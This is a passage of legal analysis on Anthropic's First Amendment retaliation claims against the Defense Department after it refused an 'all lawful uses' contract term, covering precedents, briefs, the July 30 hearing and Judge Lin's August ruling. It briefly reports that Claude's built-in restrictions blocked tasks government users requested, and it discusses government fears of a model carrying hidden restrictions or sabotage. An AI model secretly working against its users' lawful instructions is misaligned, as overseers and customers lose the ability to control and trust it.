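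In San Francisco, the government argued that Anthropic's contracting position was conduct, and it could say the same about Anthropic's attempts to defend that position in meetings. Its best precedent here is probably *Smith v. Arkansas State Highway Employees* (1979). A state commission had refused to consider employees' grievances when their union submitted them. The Supreme Court found no violation, because the First Amendment does not oblige the government to listen, respond or bargain. The Department was therefore free to reject everything Anthropic said in the meetings, or to refuse to meet at all.

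But *Smith* is about officials who ignored a petition. The Court also said that the government may not impose sanctions on people for expressing views it opposes. If Hegseth designated Anthropic because of the arguments its staff made in meetings, *Smith* would not help him.

Calling these arguments a petition gives Anthropic no more protection than calling them speech. Anthropic cited *McDonald v. Smith* (1985) for the close relation between the petition and speech rights. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to give a man special immunity from a libel suit over letters he had sent to President Reagan. Anthropic's complaint also quoted a Massachusetts ruling that retaliation claims based on petition and speech have identical elements.

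### Refusing the "all lawful uses" term

Anthropic could have stated its views on autonomous weapons publicly and privately and still signed the contract. Unlike those statements, its refusal to sign denied the Department permission to use Claude in the two ways Anthropic had ruled out. The question is whether withholding permission can be speech.

Anthropic made two arguments for that result. One relies on *Janus v. AFSCME*, in which an Illinois state employee objected to paying fees to a union he had not joined. The Supreme Court treated the union's positions in bargaining with the state as speech, partly because public-sector bargaining involves disputed policy questions. Anthropic argued that its own negotiations did too. It added that it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit, so its bargaining position reflected more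 than commercial interests.

That last point seems weak because the First Amendment does not generally give a speaker more protection for its corporate form, and a conventional company might object to autonomous weapons just as sincerely. The charter is more useful as evidence that Anthropic meant what it said.

*Janus* gives Anthropic good support for protecting the arguments it made during the negotiations, but much less for protecting its decision not to sign. The case protected a person who did not want to pay for a union's speech, and it did not stop Illinois from rejecting the union's demands. A union that argues for a raise is speaking, but its members' refusal to work for the old wage is a different kind of act, even if their reason is the same.

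The refusal could also be protected as expressive conduct, meaning an act that communicates a message. In the leading case, *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Supreme Court protected a man who burned an American flag at a political protest. Courts ask whether the person intended to convey a particular message and whether the audience was likely to understand it. Anthropic argued that it intended to communicate its principles about AI safety and that Hegseth plainly understood the message, since he complained about "sanctimonious rhetoric."

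The complaint cited a closer recent example, a June 2025 ruling by a federal judge in Massachusetts for Harvard after the government tried to keep foreign students from attending it. Harvard had rejected a set of government demands, and the judge treated "refusing to cede" on issues of public importance as protected, even when that meant rejecting contract terms. This is the best authority for Anthropic on the refusal, but it comes from a trial court whose rulings don't bind the courts in San Francisco or Washington. The demands on Harvard also covered matters such as faculty hiring and the range of opinion on campus, where universities have their own academic freedom, while the Department was asking for permission to use a product.

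***Rumsfeld v. FAIR.*** Neither Anthropic's opening brief in Washington nor the civil liberties groups' brief in San Francisco cited *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), probably because the case hurts Anthropic's argument. Law schools had restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress responded with a law that cut federal funds to universities unless recruiters got the same access as other employers. The schools argued that turning recruiters away expressed their disapproval.

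A unanimous Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the law governed what schools had to do, "not what they may or may not say." Someone who saw a recruiter interviewing students off campus could not know whether the school disapproved of the military, the school had run out of rooms, or the recruiter preferred to meet elsewhere. The school would have to explain, and Roberts thought the need for an explanation showed that the conduct was not expressive enough by itself to be protected. If adding an explanation were enough, he reasoned, anyone could turn conduct into speech by talking about it.

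This reasoning counts against treating Anthropic's refusal as protected speech. A company might reject "all lawful uses" because it objects to surveillance, or because it fears lawsuits, wants a higher price or has not tested the product. Anthropic's audience understood its reasons because Amodei had published them. Another Supreme Court decision, *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan* (2011), supports the same conclusion. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote there that acting from a deeply held belief, and wanting others to see it, "does not transform action into First Amendment speech." The case involved a different setting, a city councilman's vote, but Anthropic had similarly described its restrictions as reflecting deeply held values.

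In *Arkansas Times v. Waldrip* (2022), the full Eighth Circuit applied *FAIR* to a contractor that refused to sign a clause. Arkansas required companies that wanted public contracts to certify that they were not boycotting Israel or accept a lower price. The *Arkansas Times*, a newspaper, was not boycotting Israel but refused to certify it, and it lost advertising from a public college. The court ruled against the newspaper, reasoning that decisions about what to buy do not communicate anything without an explanation, so the state could require a promise about them. The decision does not bind the Ninth Circuit or the D.C. Circuit, but it helps the Department because its facts are very similar to Anthropic's.

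Although *FAIR* weakens the claim that Anthropic's refusal was speech, it strengthens the claim that the Department could not punish Anthropic for its public criticism. Roberts stressed that the law schools could criticize the military's policy as much as they liked and still keep their funding. If the government had cut off only the schools that complained, the case would have been about retaliation, and how the schools handled recruiters' visits would not have settled it.

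***Agency for International Development v. AOSI.*** *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned a law that funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The groups feared that this would alienate people they were trying to help. Roberts, writing for the majority, held that the government may decide what its own program pays for but may not use the funding to control what recipients say outside the program. The condition did control that speech, because a group that had adopted the government's opinion as its own could not express a different one elsewhere.

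The "all lawful uses" term looks like a permissible condition under this test because it concerned the Department's use of a product the Department was paying for. Signing the contract would not have required Anthropic to say that autonomous weapons were safe or to stop lobbying Congress to ban them. The answer would change if the Department had demanded that Anthropic withdraw its civilian usage policy, endorse the Department's view of surveillance law or stop Amodei from writing essays. *AOSI* would also be easier to invoke if the government had offered to lift the designation in return for the company's silence.

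Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a legal blog post, takes a similar view of the refusal. It argues that Anthropic was trying to avoid complicity in acts it thought wrong, and that punishing someone for that is not automatically retaliation for speech. But it cites Trump's and Hegseth's descriptions of the company as evidence that speech mattered anyway, calling them "essentially admissions" that Anthropic's expression was part of what annoyed the administration. This seems right. A pacifist who refuses to build a weapon may deserve protection from another source, such as a religious freedom statute, but his free speech claim is strongest when officials object to what he says.

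Katsas held that Anthropic's refusal had caused the exclusion and that its advocacy had not, and then rejected the claim. That follows only if the refusal is not protected activity, though he did not need to say so explicitly. He does not discuss *Janus* or *Johnson* in the reasoning that Reason reprinted, so he seems to have treated the point as settled, although Anthropic had spent about three pages disputing it.

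### What Claude is built and licensed to do

Anthropic restricts Claude through both its usage policy and its training, so Claude could still decline a task that a customer has permission for under the policy.

Anthropic claimed protection only for the policy, which it posts on its website and described as an extension of its public speech about responsible AI. The text is speech, and the government could not punish a company for publishing its opinion that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance. But the same sentences also work as license terms, like a lease clause against subletting, and posting a lease online does not turn every dispute with a tenant into a free speech case. Anthropic did not argue in its complaint or in its opening brief in Washington that Claude's training or answers are themselves its speech.

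FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic, began from the fact that people choose how Claude behaves. Anthropic trains Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model evaluates and revises its own answers against written principles, such as respect for privacy and political freedom. FIRE argued that these principles are the company's editorial judgments and that Claude's answers carry them out. A safeguard might, for example, stop Claude from searching social media for criticism of the government and unmasking the anonymous people who wrote it. On FIRE's view, a demand to remove such a safeguard is a demand that Anthropic say something it does not believe, or stay silent where it wants to object.

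The best recent authority for this theory is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. FIRE reasoned that the government cannot make an AI company operate without safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper which articles to print.

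TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) made a shorter and more cautious version of the argument in Washington. It called Claude an "expressive product" and said that forcing a contractor to change its message would raise serious concerns about compelled speech. It also counted the terms of use of the associations' members, and their competition for government business, as speech. A theory that broad covers nearly everything a software company does, so it is hard to imagine a procurement dispute that would not involve the First Amendment.

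*303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) may be the Supreme Court decision that helps the design theory most, but neither brief cited it. Lorie Smith wanted to sell wedding websites, and Colorado's antidiscrimination law would have required her to make them for same-sex weddings too. Justice Gorsuch wrote for six justices that the state could not make her create expression that contradicted her beliefs, even though her business served the public. A software company can therefore sell an expressive product and still refuse to produce a particular message.

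Smith's case differs from Anthropic's in two major ways. First, Colorado had agreed that Smith's sites would be original, customized and expressive, so the justices did not have to decide whether they were speech. The Department made no such concession about Claude. Second, Colorado was regulating every business in the state, whereas the Department wanted to buy something. A customer who wants particular words on a wedding website does not violate the designer's rights by going elsewhere when she refuses.

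The comparison would be much closer if Hegseth had carried out his threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. A court would then have had to decide whether the government could order Anthropic to supply a version of Claude that would do what the company had trained Claude not to do. The claim that reached judgment instead alleged that the government punished Anthropic for refusing.

It is also unclear whether the Department asked for any change to the model. According to Parloff, Harlow said in July that the Department had never asked Anthropic for a special version of Claude and only wanted to use the product without outside limits. If so, the contract term would have changed the customer's permissions without changing Claude's training. FIRE argued that the Department was in practice demanding a different Claude. That is plausible if the existing safeguards would have blocked the uses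 the Department had in mind, but it is still an inference about a negotiation over legal language.

Much of what the Department might want Claude to do is also hard to describe as speech. FIRE's own example was a system that reads intelligence, selects targets, chooses weapons and launches missiles without a human. Reading and selecting involve words, but launching a missile doesn't express an opinion. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, the Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech but still allowed the government to restrict what the code did. A court could similarly protect an essay Claude writes but not its control of a drone.

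Another problem is that Anthropic's employees do not choose each of Claude's answers. In her concurrence in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice about a given post if a platform's owners tell an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and the system works out what that means. Anthropic has a better reply than most developers because it writes down the principles and trains Claude on them, but the principles are general and the answers are not predictable in detail. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), which FIRE quoted, the Ninth Circuit treated the expressiveness of an algorithm as dependent on the facts about that algorithm, and it left most of California's law on addictive social media feeds in place.

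The theory could also cause problems for people who want AI regulation. If forcing a company to remove a safeguard compels speech, requiring one might too. FIRE quoted a law review article by Gilad Abiri that made this point about laws dictating the principles companies use to train their models. A developer could use the argument made by Anthropic's supporters to challenge such a law, even though Anthropic has spent years asking governments to regulate companies like itself.

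The Washington case shows a more immediate drawback, which is that the more fully Claude expresses its maker's values, the more reason a military customer has to worry about how those values will affect an operation. The D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei's explanation that training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality," and the majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. In San Francisco, Harlow said that a future version of Claude might contain a "corporate moral judgment" the Department did not know about. An advocate could use almost the same evidence to show that Claude's design is speech and that it is a security risk, and the First Amendment does not remove that risk just because the design is expressive.

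Lin avoided most of these problems in March by resting the claim on what Anthropic said when it took the dispute public. She held that the company's explanation of its contracting position was protected speech even if the position itself was not. Her August judgment seems similarly limited. The EFF, which had joined FIRE's brief, welcomed the result but reported that Lin left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are "protected speech in their own right."

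### Three hypothetical companies

The outcome of a retaliation claim depends heavily on the choice of theory. Suppose the Department offers three AI suppliers the "all lawful uses" term. The first declines without giving anyone a reason. The second publishes an article calling autonomous weapons reckless but signs. The third publishes the same article and declines. The Department then designates all three as supply chain risks, and each sues for retaliation.

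| What counts as protected | Declines silently | Criticizes publicly but signs | Criticizes publicly and declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | No claim | Strong claim | Claim if the criticism made the difference |
| Petitioning officials | No claim, because it gave them no arguments | Only if it also argued its case to officials and they punished it for that | Same as for the company that signed |
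| The refusal itself | Weak claim, because nobody can tell what the refusal means | No claim, because it did not refuse | Claim even if the refusal was the only cause |
| Usage restrictions and model design | Possible claim without a public word | Probably none for retaliation | Claim even if keeping the restrictions was the only cause |

The silent company has the weakest First Amendment case under existing law. *FAIR* seems to rule out treating its refusal as a message, and it made no argument to officials that could count as a petition. It would have to rely on FIRE's theory that keeping a safeguard is expression, and then persuade a judge that it kept the safeguard because of its values rather than, say, to save money on testing. Even if it lost that claim, it could still argue that Hegseth exceeded the supply chain statute or denied it a fair hearing, and those might be good arguments.

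The company that signed has the clearest speech claim of the three. Because it accepted the Department's term, the Department cannot cite a refusal as its reason for acting. The Department would have to argue that the article revealed a danger, perhaps that a supplier with such opinions might slip a hidden restriction into the next version of its model. Under *Mitchell*, the article could be evidence of that danger if it hinted at such a plan, but not if it said only that autonomous weapons are reckless. If officials could infer sabotage from disagreement, contractors would have very little freedom to disagree. If the company had signed only because of a threat, it might also have a separate coercion claim, but it could not call its signature a protected refusal.

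The third company is in Anthropic's position. Under the theory that protects only public statements, it wins if the Department would have left the silent company alone or treated it less harshly, and loses if the Department would have designated both. This comparison is the same-decision defense from *Mt. Healthy*, and it removes most of the advantage that the theory seems to give a supplier for calling a press conference before turning down a contract.

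If the refusal itself counts as speech, Judge Lin would have to compare Anthropic with a supplier that accepted the term rather than with the silent company. The government has already told her that it would have left Anthropic alone if the company had accepted the term. That statement is at least an attempt at a defense under the narrower theory, but under the broader one it comes close to an admission that protected speech caused the designation.

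## When the government punishes as a customer and when as a sovereign

In an ordinary retaliation case, the government loses if it harmed someone because of protected speech and would not have acted otherwise. When the government is the speaker's employer or customer, it can admit that the speech was the reason and still win by showing that the speech interfered too much with the work it was paying for. Lawyers call this defense *Pickering* balancing, and the government relied on it in the San Francisco case. Anthropic replied that Trump and Hegseth could not use this defense because they had acted as sovereigns, using powers that a customer does not have.

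Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained that latitude in *Waters v. Churchill* (1994), a case about a nurse whom a public hospital had fired over remarks to a colleague. O'Connor wrote that the government cannot restrict the public's speech just to run more efficiently, but that efficiency matters a great deal when the government acts as an employer. For example, a city can dismiss a receptionist for being rude to visitors, even though it cannot fine residents for being rude to one another.

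### Pickering and public employees

Marvin Pickering taught at a high school in Will County, Illinois. In 1964, after voters had rejected a school tax increase, he wrote to a local newspaper to criticize how the school board had raised and spent money, particularly on athletics. He also accused the superintendent of trying to keep teachers from opposing a bond issue. The board found that the letter contained false statements and harmed the efficient running of the schools, and it fired him.

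Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), weighed Pickering's interest as a citizen in commenting on public matters against the state's interest as an employer in providing services efficiently. The state's interest was weak in this case. Pickering did not work closely with the board members or the superintendent, so his letter had not damaged a relationship that depended on personal loyalty. The letter had not disrupted his teaching either. Marshall noted that everyone but the board had greeted it with "massive apathy and total disbelief." Some of Pickering's claims were wrong, but nobody had shown that he knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

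The Court later made the test easier for employers. In *Connick v. Myers* (1983), it upheld the firing of a New Orleans prosecutor who had circulated a questionnaire about morale and management in her office. The majority considered most of the questionnaire a personal grievance, which gets very little protection, and held that a supervisor need not wait for speech to disrupt the office before acting. Amodei was writing about war and surveillance, so the Department could not have dismissed his statements as a private grievance. But if the balance applied, *Connick* required the Department to prove only that it had reasonably predicted serious trouble, not that Anthropic had sabotaged anything.

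### Umbehr, O'Hare and government contractors

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and persistently criticized the county commissioners at meetings and in local newspapers. He attacked their spending and landfill fees and accused them of breaking the state's open meetings law. In 1991 they ended his contract.

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), O'Connor wrote for seven justices that the First Amendment protects an independent contractor from losing existing government work because of what he says. That protection applied even though the county could have dropped Umbehr for no reason. The threat of losing valuable work can silence a contractor as well as an employee, and contractors often know what is wrong with the agencies they serve. Contractors usually work at a greater distance from officials than employees do, which is an argument for giving them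 more protection, but they also usually have other customers, which is an argument for giving them less. O'Connor thought *Pickering* was flexible enough to allow for both differences.

She also wrote that if Umbehr proved that his criticism had motivated the commissioners, they could still win on the same-decision defense by showing that they would have ended the contract anyway. If that failed, they could win on the balance by showing that the county's legitimate interests as a contractor, "deferentially viewed," outweighed the interest in free speech.

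O'Connor described a spectrum of relationships with the government, from employees to people who claim a tax exemption or use a public facility, whose opinions the government has no legitimate interest in suppressing. Contractors fall between the two. A company that sells software to one department but has mostly private customers is presumably further from the employees than a county's regular trash hauler is.

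Umbehr already had a contract, and O'Connor declined to decide whether a business only bidding for one has the same protection. Lower courts have since disagreed. The Third Circuit refused to extend *Umbehr* to a would-be contractor in *McClintock v. Eichelberger* (1999), while the Fifth Circuit allowed a claim by a low bidder in *Oscar Renda Contracting v. City of Lubbock* (2006). Anthropic had agreements with the Department and the General Services Administration, so it was in Umbehr's position under those agreements. But the government could argue that Anthropic was only a possible bidder at agencies that had never bought Claude.

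The Court decided *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996) on the same day. Since 1965, John Gratzianna's towing company had been on an Illinois city's list of firms for the police to call. According to his complaint, he refused to contribute to the mayor's 1993 campaign and put up posters for the mayor's opponent, and the city then removed the company from the list. Justice Anthony Kennedy, also writing for seven justices, held that such retaliation would violate the First Amendment even though the city could have stopped calling the company for no reason.

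Under Kennedy's opinion in *O'Hare*, when officials punish someone purely for political allegiance, a court asks only whether that allegiance is a reasonable requirement for the job, which it plainly is not for a tow truck driver. When they also punish particular statements, the court has to weigh the interests as in *Pickering*. Trump's description of Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company" gives it some basis for invoking *O'Hare*, since conservative opinions are not a reasonable requirement for supplying the Treasury with a chatbot. But Trump complained about the company's terms in the same post, and Anthropic's claim is mostly about what Amodei said, so a court would probably treat this as a case about speech.

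### From a canceled contract to a boycott

The Department's mildest option was to stop buying Claude. Anthropic does not challenge its right to do that, but two groups that supported the company disagreed about whether it would have been lawful. Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, wrote in a brief to Lin that a buyer has to consider the ethical limits a vendor puts on its product, so the Department could have ended its contract. FIRE argued that even this decision was "highly suspect" because of the retaliatory motive. Both can be right, because the Department may drop a supplier for refusing a term, but under *Umbehr* it would have to justify dropping one for criticizing the Department in the press.

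The two supply chain designations went further by excluding Anthropic from future contracts and subcontracts on the work they covered. A private manufacturer might similarly tell its suppliers not to put a certain company's parts in its machines. But it could not invoke a national security statute to skip the usual procedures for excluding a contractor, and few people would take its decision as an official finding that the company might commit sabotage.

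The Presidential Directive is mostly unconnected to the Department's work. The government's best argument is probably that the United States is one customer with many branches, and that a corporate headquarters may order all its subsidiaries to drop a supplier. But under *Umbehr* the government must identify a legitimate interest *as a contractor*, and it is hard to see what interest the National Endowment for the Arts had in avoiding Claude because of a dispute about weapons. Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation made a related argument based on the HIV funding case, *AOSI*, that the government may not punish a company's point of view by withholding contracts that have "nothing whatsoever to do with" that view.

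The secondary boycott involved no government purchase from Anthropic at all. Hegseth was using the government's buying power to control dealings between private companies.

### Anthropic's losses

A retaliation claim requires an action that would deter an ordinary speaker, and every measure on this scale probably would. Umbehr's case concerned a rural county's trash contract, and Anthropic stood to lose far more. The government did not dispute the point in San Francisco. Anthropic's evidence of its losses still matters because it shows how much more the broader measures could hurt a company than a canceled contract would.

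Anthropic had expected its public sector business to bring in several hundred million dollars of annual recurring revenue in 2026. That revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January, and the company projected billions of dollars over five years. After February 27, it predicted that the business would shrink substantially or disappear. Some agencies publicly announced that they were dropping Claude. The State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services also told their staff they would follow Trump's order, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Anthropic it was shutting Claude down. These figures and reports come from company executives' sworn statements, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized in March.

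The losses spread quickly to private business. One partner, which paid Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Three government contractors ended their contracts with Anthropic or were told by the government to do so. Three nearly signed deals, worth more than $180 million in total, collapsed. Other customers asked for shorter or smaller contracts, or the right to leave at any time. According to the sworn statement that Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation cited, a national grocery chain, a pharmaceutical company and several financial firms also became reluctant to work with Anthropic.

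Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The range is wide because the loss depended on how broadly customers read the measures. Anthropic prepared these estimates within about ten days of Trump's post, for a lawsuit in which it wanted the damage to look serious, so they are weaker evidence of harm than the canceled deals.

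It is also hard to tell which measure caused which loss. The shutdowns at civilian agencies and the lost FDA work probably resulted from the Presidential Directive, since neither of the Department's designations covered them. The grocery chain may have feared the secondary boycott, or it may simply not have wanted a supplier in a public fight with the president. Law firms told clients with government contracts to audit their "Anthropic exposure" and prepare alternatives, which was sensible if there was any chance that Hegseth meant what he had posted.

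In April, the D.C. Circuit described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," while Judge Lin thought the measures would cripple Anthropic. They differed partly because the D.C. Circuit was considering a single designation and weighing the financial harm against the danger of interfering in military procurement during a war. Lin was also considering the government-wide ban and the boycott.

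The legal test is about speech, however, so a large financial loss matters mainly because other people can see it and may keep quiet as a result. Lin cited a brief by 37 people who work on AI, who said the measures discouraged professional debate about the risks of advanced systems. She also cited a group of investors who feared for the speech they rely on when deciding which companies share their values. Most of Anthropic's customers stayed, but that does not matter much. Umbehr replaced much of his lost work by contracting directly with five of the six cities he had served, and O'Connor treated this as relevant to his remedy, not as a reason to reject his claim.

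### Pressure through third parties

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is the closest Supreme Court precedent for the secondary boycott. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. The agency had been investigating insurance policies that the NRA, a gun rights group, endorsed for its members, and some of those policies broke state law. After a mass shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped doing business with the group. She also sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider how dealing with the NRA and similar groups could harm their reputations. Lloyd's and two other companies agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance in New York, including lawful policies.

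Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for a unanimous Court that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticize the NRA and try to persuade others to avoid it, but she may not threaten its business partners to punish its advocacy. Sotomayor considered Vullo's choice of words, her power over the people she addressed, whether they took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. Sotomayor also explained that this kind of pressure works so well because an insurer has little stake in the NRA's message, and so has little reason to risk a regulator's anger for it.

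Most of these points weigh against Hegseth's post. He gave an order to companies that depend on the Department for contracts, and many of Anthropic's customers took the measures seriously enough to ask about them. Vullo had at least investigated real violations by the insurers, while Hegseth did not accuse the contractors of anything.

The government would have a weak defense if it argued that Hegseth had no authority to impose the boycott, while Vullo had real power over insurers. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which FIRE cited along with *Vullo*, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but it mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers followed up with visits. The Supreme Court found the system unconstitutional because the distributors had good reason to obey. Defense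 contractors who read Hegseth's post in February also had good reason to comply.

FIRE also quoted the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), a case in which a sheriff had pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop processing payments for a website that ran sex ads. Judge Richard Posner compared the tactic to killing a person by cutting off his oxygen instead of shooting him. FIRE applied the comparison to the supply chain designation, but it fits the boycott better because the boycott was the measure aimed at Anthropic's private business.

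### The July 30 argument

The government first mentioned *Pickering* at the March hearing, without having briefed it. Lin ruled that it had waived the argument for that stage of the case, and that the argument would have failed anyway because officials must show that their interests outweigh the speech, and these officials had not tried to do so. By July she was taking the argument more seriously. Before the summary judgment hearing, she sent the lawyers five questions, the first of which was whether *Pickering* applies at all when the government does more than end a contract. Parloff paraphrased the exchange as it happened, so the wording here is approximate.

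Harlow, for the Justice Department, said that *Pickering* applied because the government had acted as a contractor. He said it would not apply if the government were using a more general regulatory power. Lin asked whether it would apply if officials ended a contract and then announced that they were making a public example of the company to deter others from criticizing them. Harlow thought it still would, at least if the message was for other contractors.

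*United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995) suggests this answer would help the government less than it seems. Congress had prohibited federal employees from accepting payment for speeches and articles. The Supreme Court applied *Pickering* but required a stronger justification than it would for disciplining one worker, because the ban deterred many people from speaking. That was a general law, while Hegseth acted against one company. Still, if he meant to warn a whole industry, there is a good argument for requiring a stronger justification even within the framework the government prefers.

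Lin then turned to her hypothetical about a drone company. Harlow said that *Pickering* would cover the government's own contractual relations with the company, but that warning others not to do business with it "gets more into regulatory capacity." Lin asked about a billboard that also warned that nobody had better do business with the company "or else," and Harlow said this was veering toward sovereign or regulatory power. He said the secondary boycott was no longer in the case, but that an across-the-board version would also be closer to regulation. He added that courts did not appear to have extended *Pickering* to contracts unrelated to the Department's covered systems.

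Harlow conceded a significant point in these answers. He accepted that the government no longer has a customer's latitude when it tells other people whom they may deal with. Hegseth's post had done that. But Harlow did not say that the boycott was unconstitutional, and he would not give a categorical answer about a version that the Department had actually enforced.

Harlow was less willing to concede limits on the government's power over its own contractors. Lin asked him to imagine that officials ended all defense contracts with anyone who had ever criticized the president, on the theory that critics might be anti-American and could not be trusted. He said that *Pickering* would apply and that the result would depend on the facts the government presented. Lin said she was surprised he could not simply say yes in what seemed an easy case. Harlow did say that the Supreme Court had never recognized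 dislike of criticism as a legitimate interest, and he distinguished it from the Department's security concerns. His reluctance is understandable, since a lawyer who agrees that acting on one kind of distrust is unconstitutional will have to explain why the next kind is different. His answer also showed how little *Pickering* might protect a contractor if officials could treat any criticism as a reason for distrust.

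Mongan, arguing for Anthropic, said that *Pickering* applies only when the relationship is employment or something very similar and the government has taken an ordinary management step. He said that supplying frontier AI to the Department was "not remotely analogous" to anything an employee does. He argued that the court could look to the procurement laws to see how the government normally manages suppliers, and that the Department had not followed those laws. In his view, each of the challenged measures was an exercise of sovereign power, including the Section 3252 designation, because the Department had used a national security authority in an unprecedented way.

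Mongan's argument about the relationship seems weaker than his argument about the measures. The Supreme Court applied *Pickering* to Umbehr even though hauling trash is not much like working in a county office. The Ninth Circuit, whose precedents bind Lin, went further in *Riley's American Heritage Farms v. Elsasser* (2022). It used the *Pickering* framework for a California school district that had stopped sending field trips to a historical farm because of its owner's tweets. If a farm that hosts field trips is enough like an employee, an AI company with Top Secret clearance probably is too. But the school district had only ended its own field trips, without banning the farm from doing business with every other public body in the country, and Mongan accepted that *Pickering* could cover the use of ordinary procurement authority.

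Harlow fairly objected that "sovereign" was imprecise because everything the government does is sovereign. He had already suggested a more useful test when he said that *Pickering* would be hard to apply to an action with no connection to a government contract. The Department's decision about what to install on its own classified network clearly has such a connection, but the boycott does not.

The lawyers also disagreed about whether Lin should consider the measures together. Harlow said that Lin should analyze each action separately because the defendants were "not a monolith" and the president has powers that Hegseth lacks. Mongan replied that Trump's and Hegseth's posts and the designations that followed were entangled. The government had good reason to want the designations considered separately, since they would look more like purchasing decisions on their own than as part of a campaign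 by a sovereign to punish Anthropic.

### The August ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic four weeks later. Law&Crime's *Judge finds 'empty invocation of national security' was no 'blank check'* (2026) quoted her as writing that the Department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but that the "broad measures" against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless." MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also reported that the Department could still choose another vendor by lawful means. Lin thus distinguished what a customer normally does from what Trump and Hegseth did, but she did not necessarily reject *Pickering*.

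Neither Law&Crime nor the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* (2026) mentioned *Pickering* in reporting the decision, but the findings they quoted would defeat the government whether or not its balancing test applies. Lin wrote that officials had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticizing them, which establishes a retaliatory motive. She also wrote that they had no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The fear of sabotage was the government's main interest as a customer, so without it the government has almost nothing to weigh against the speech. Mongan had told Lin in July that Anthropic should win under *Pickering* too.

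### The claim under each framework

The choice of framework matters only if the government would not have taken the measure had Anthropic kept quiet. Katsas found that the government would have taken it anyway, so he did not need to balance anything. The table is based on the opposite assumption.

| Measure | Ordinary retaliation rule | *Pickering* balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Department's contracts, which Anthropic does not challenge | Anthropic would win | The government could well win if the publicity had damaged a relationship that depended on trust |
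| Supply chain designations | Anthropic wins | The result depends on whether officials had reasonable grounds to distrust Claude |
| Government-wide ban | Anthropic wins | Anthropic probably still wins, because most agencies had no stake in the dispute |
| Secondary boycott | Anthropic wins | Balancing probably does not apply, by the government's own account |

The government would have a respectable argument for ending its own contracts. Pickering had criticized officials he rarely met, while Amodei publicly criticized the position of people with whom his company was still negotiating. The Department also depends on an AI supplier for regular updates, which it cannot inspect as thoroughly as it can a rifle. Thayer (2026) made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, writing that Lin had given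 too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it has more to do with Anthropic's terms than with Amodei's statements. The contrast with Pickering is also less persuasive because Umbehr had criticized the officials who controlled his contract.

The designations are the difficult case. If the Department distrusted Anthropic, it had a legitimate interest in keeping Claude from returning through a subcontractor, and canceling its own agreement would not have prevented that. But a contract clause might have prevented it without suggesting that Anthropic could be a saboteur. A judge might accept the designations if she defers to the Department's view of what its systems need, but probably not if she asks what they added to simply not buying Claude.

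The source of the distrust also matters. If Hegseth's staff honestly first began to doubt Anthropic because it had taken the dispute to the press, then under the ordinary rule their doubt would be close to an admission of retaliation, since it would mean that the speech had caused the designation. Under *Pickering*, the same doubt would be the government's defense, and Lin would have to decide whether it was reasonable and serious enough to outweigh Amodei's right to speak.

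## The evidence about why the government acted

Officials rarely write down that they are punishing someone for speaking, so judges usually infer the motive from what the officials said, when they acted and whether their stated reasons make sense. Anthropic had better evidence than most plaintiffs because Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions in angry social media posts, and Emil Michael had complained about the company's dealings with the press in the memorandum that justified the designation. The government answered that the Department had lost trust in a supplier whose product it could not fully inspect, and that it had specific facts to support its distrust.

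Anthropic could not win its retaliation claim just by showing that the security rationale was a pretext. Hegseth might have used the supply chain label to pressure the company into accepting the "all lawful uses" term, without caring what Amodei wrote about it. That would probably be an abuse of the statute, but it would not be retaliation for speech unless refusing the term was itself speech. Much of the evidence is consistent with both a pressure tactic and retaliation for speech.

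### The posts of February 27

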